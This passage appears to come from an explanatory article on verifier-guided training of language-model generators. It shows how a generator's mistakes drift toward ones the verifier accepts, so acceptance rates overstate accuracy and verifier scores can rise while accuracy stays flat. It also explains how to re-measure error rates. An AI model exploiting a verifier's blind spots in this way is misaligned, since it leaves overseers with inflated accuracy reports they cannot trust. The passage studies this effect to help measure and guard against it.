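| 2 | 85.3% | 87% | 94.6% | 85.7% |

The generator improves because it stops making obvious mistakes. Nearly all its remaining mistakes are plausible, so after two rounds the verifier adds less than half a percentage point. The verifier now accepts 89.6% of answers. From that acceptance rate, the earlier formula would estimate the generator's accuracy at 99%, but its actual accuracy is 85%.

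If the verifier accepted every plausible mistake but still only 90% of correct answers, the generator's accuracy would peak at 82.5% after two rounds, then fall to 50% after 17. Reinforcement learning could also lead the generator to make mistakes that it almost never made originally, and nobody had measured the verifier on those.

Wu and Raghunathan observed a related effect without any training. As the generator revised its solutions in response to an untrained verifier, the verifier's scores rose from round to round while accuracy stayed flat. When they later trained a generator with feedback from a fixed student, they rewarded the generator only if its final answer matched the known one, and did not use the student's verdicts as the reward. On hard maths problems, the accuracy of the generator's first attempts, before any feedback, rose from 36.7% to 47.7%. Continuing the ordinary training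 for the same number of steps brought no improvement.

Even training a generator with a reward based on true answers can change a verifier's error rates, because it changes which mistakes the generator still makes. Zhang and colleagues give this as the reason a general-purpose scoring model did badly on their trained generators. Picking its highest-scored solution out of 16 gave 85.0% accuracy on MATH500 for the larger generator and 86.0% for the smaller one, both below a plain majority vote. The scoring model may also simply have been weak on these problems.

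Measuring the error rates again requires new answers from the current generator, produced under the conditions in which people will use it. If users will see the best of 16 answers, or an answer revised after feedback, those are the answers to label. Neither the generator nor the verifier should have been trained on the questions. The labels must come from something other than the verifier, such as known answers, a proof checker or an expert.

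The number of labels needed depends mainly on how many of the sampled answers are wrong. Estimating an FPR near 30% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 320 wrong answers to different questions. Finding that many requires labelling about 800 answers from a generator that is right 60% of the time, but about 6,500 from one that is right 95% of the time. A user who needs only the precision can label just the accepted answers, and about 230 are enough for the same margin if precision is near 82%. Labels used to choose a cut-off or a stopping point can make the result look too good, so the final measurement needs different labels.

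Updating the verifier along with the generator can limit how far the error rates drift. *RL Tango* (2025) updates its verifier once for every three generator updates, and Zhang and colleagues train their model's verdicts only on its recent solutions. Each update to either model can change the error rates again, so a measurement made before the last update may be out of date.
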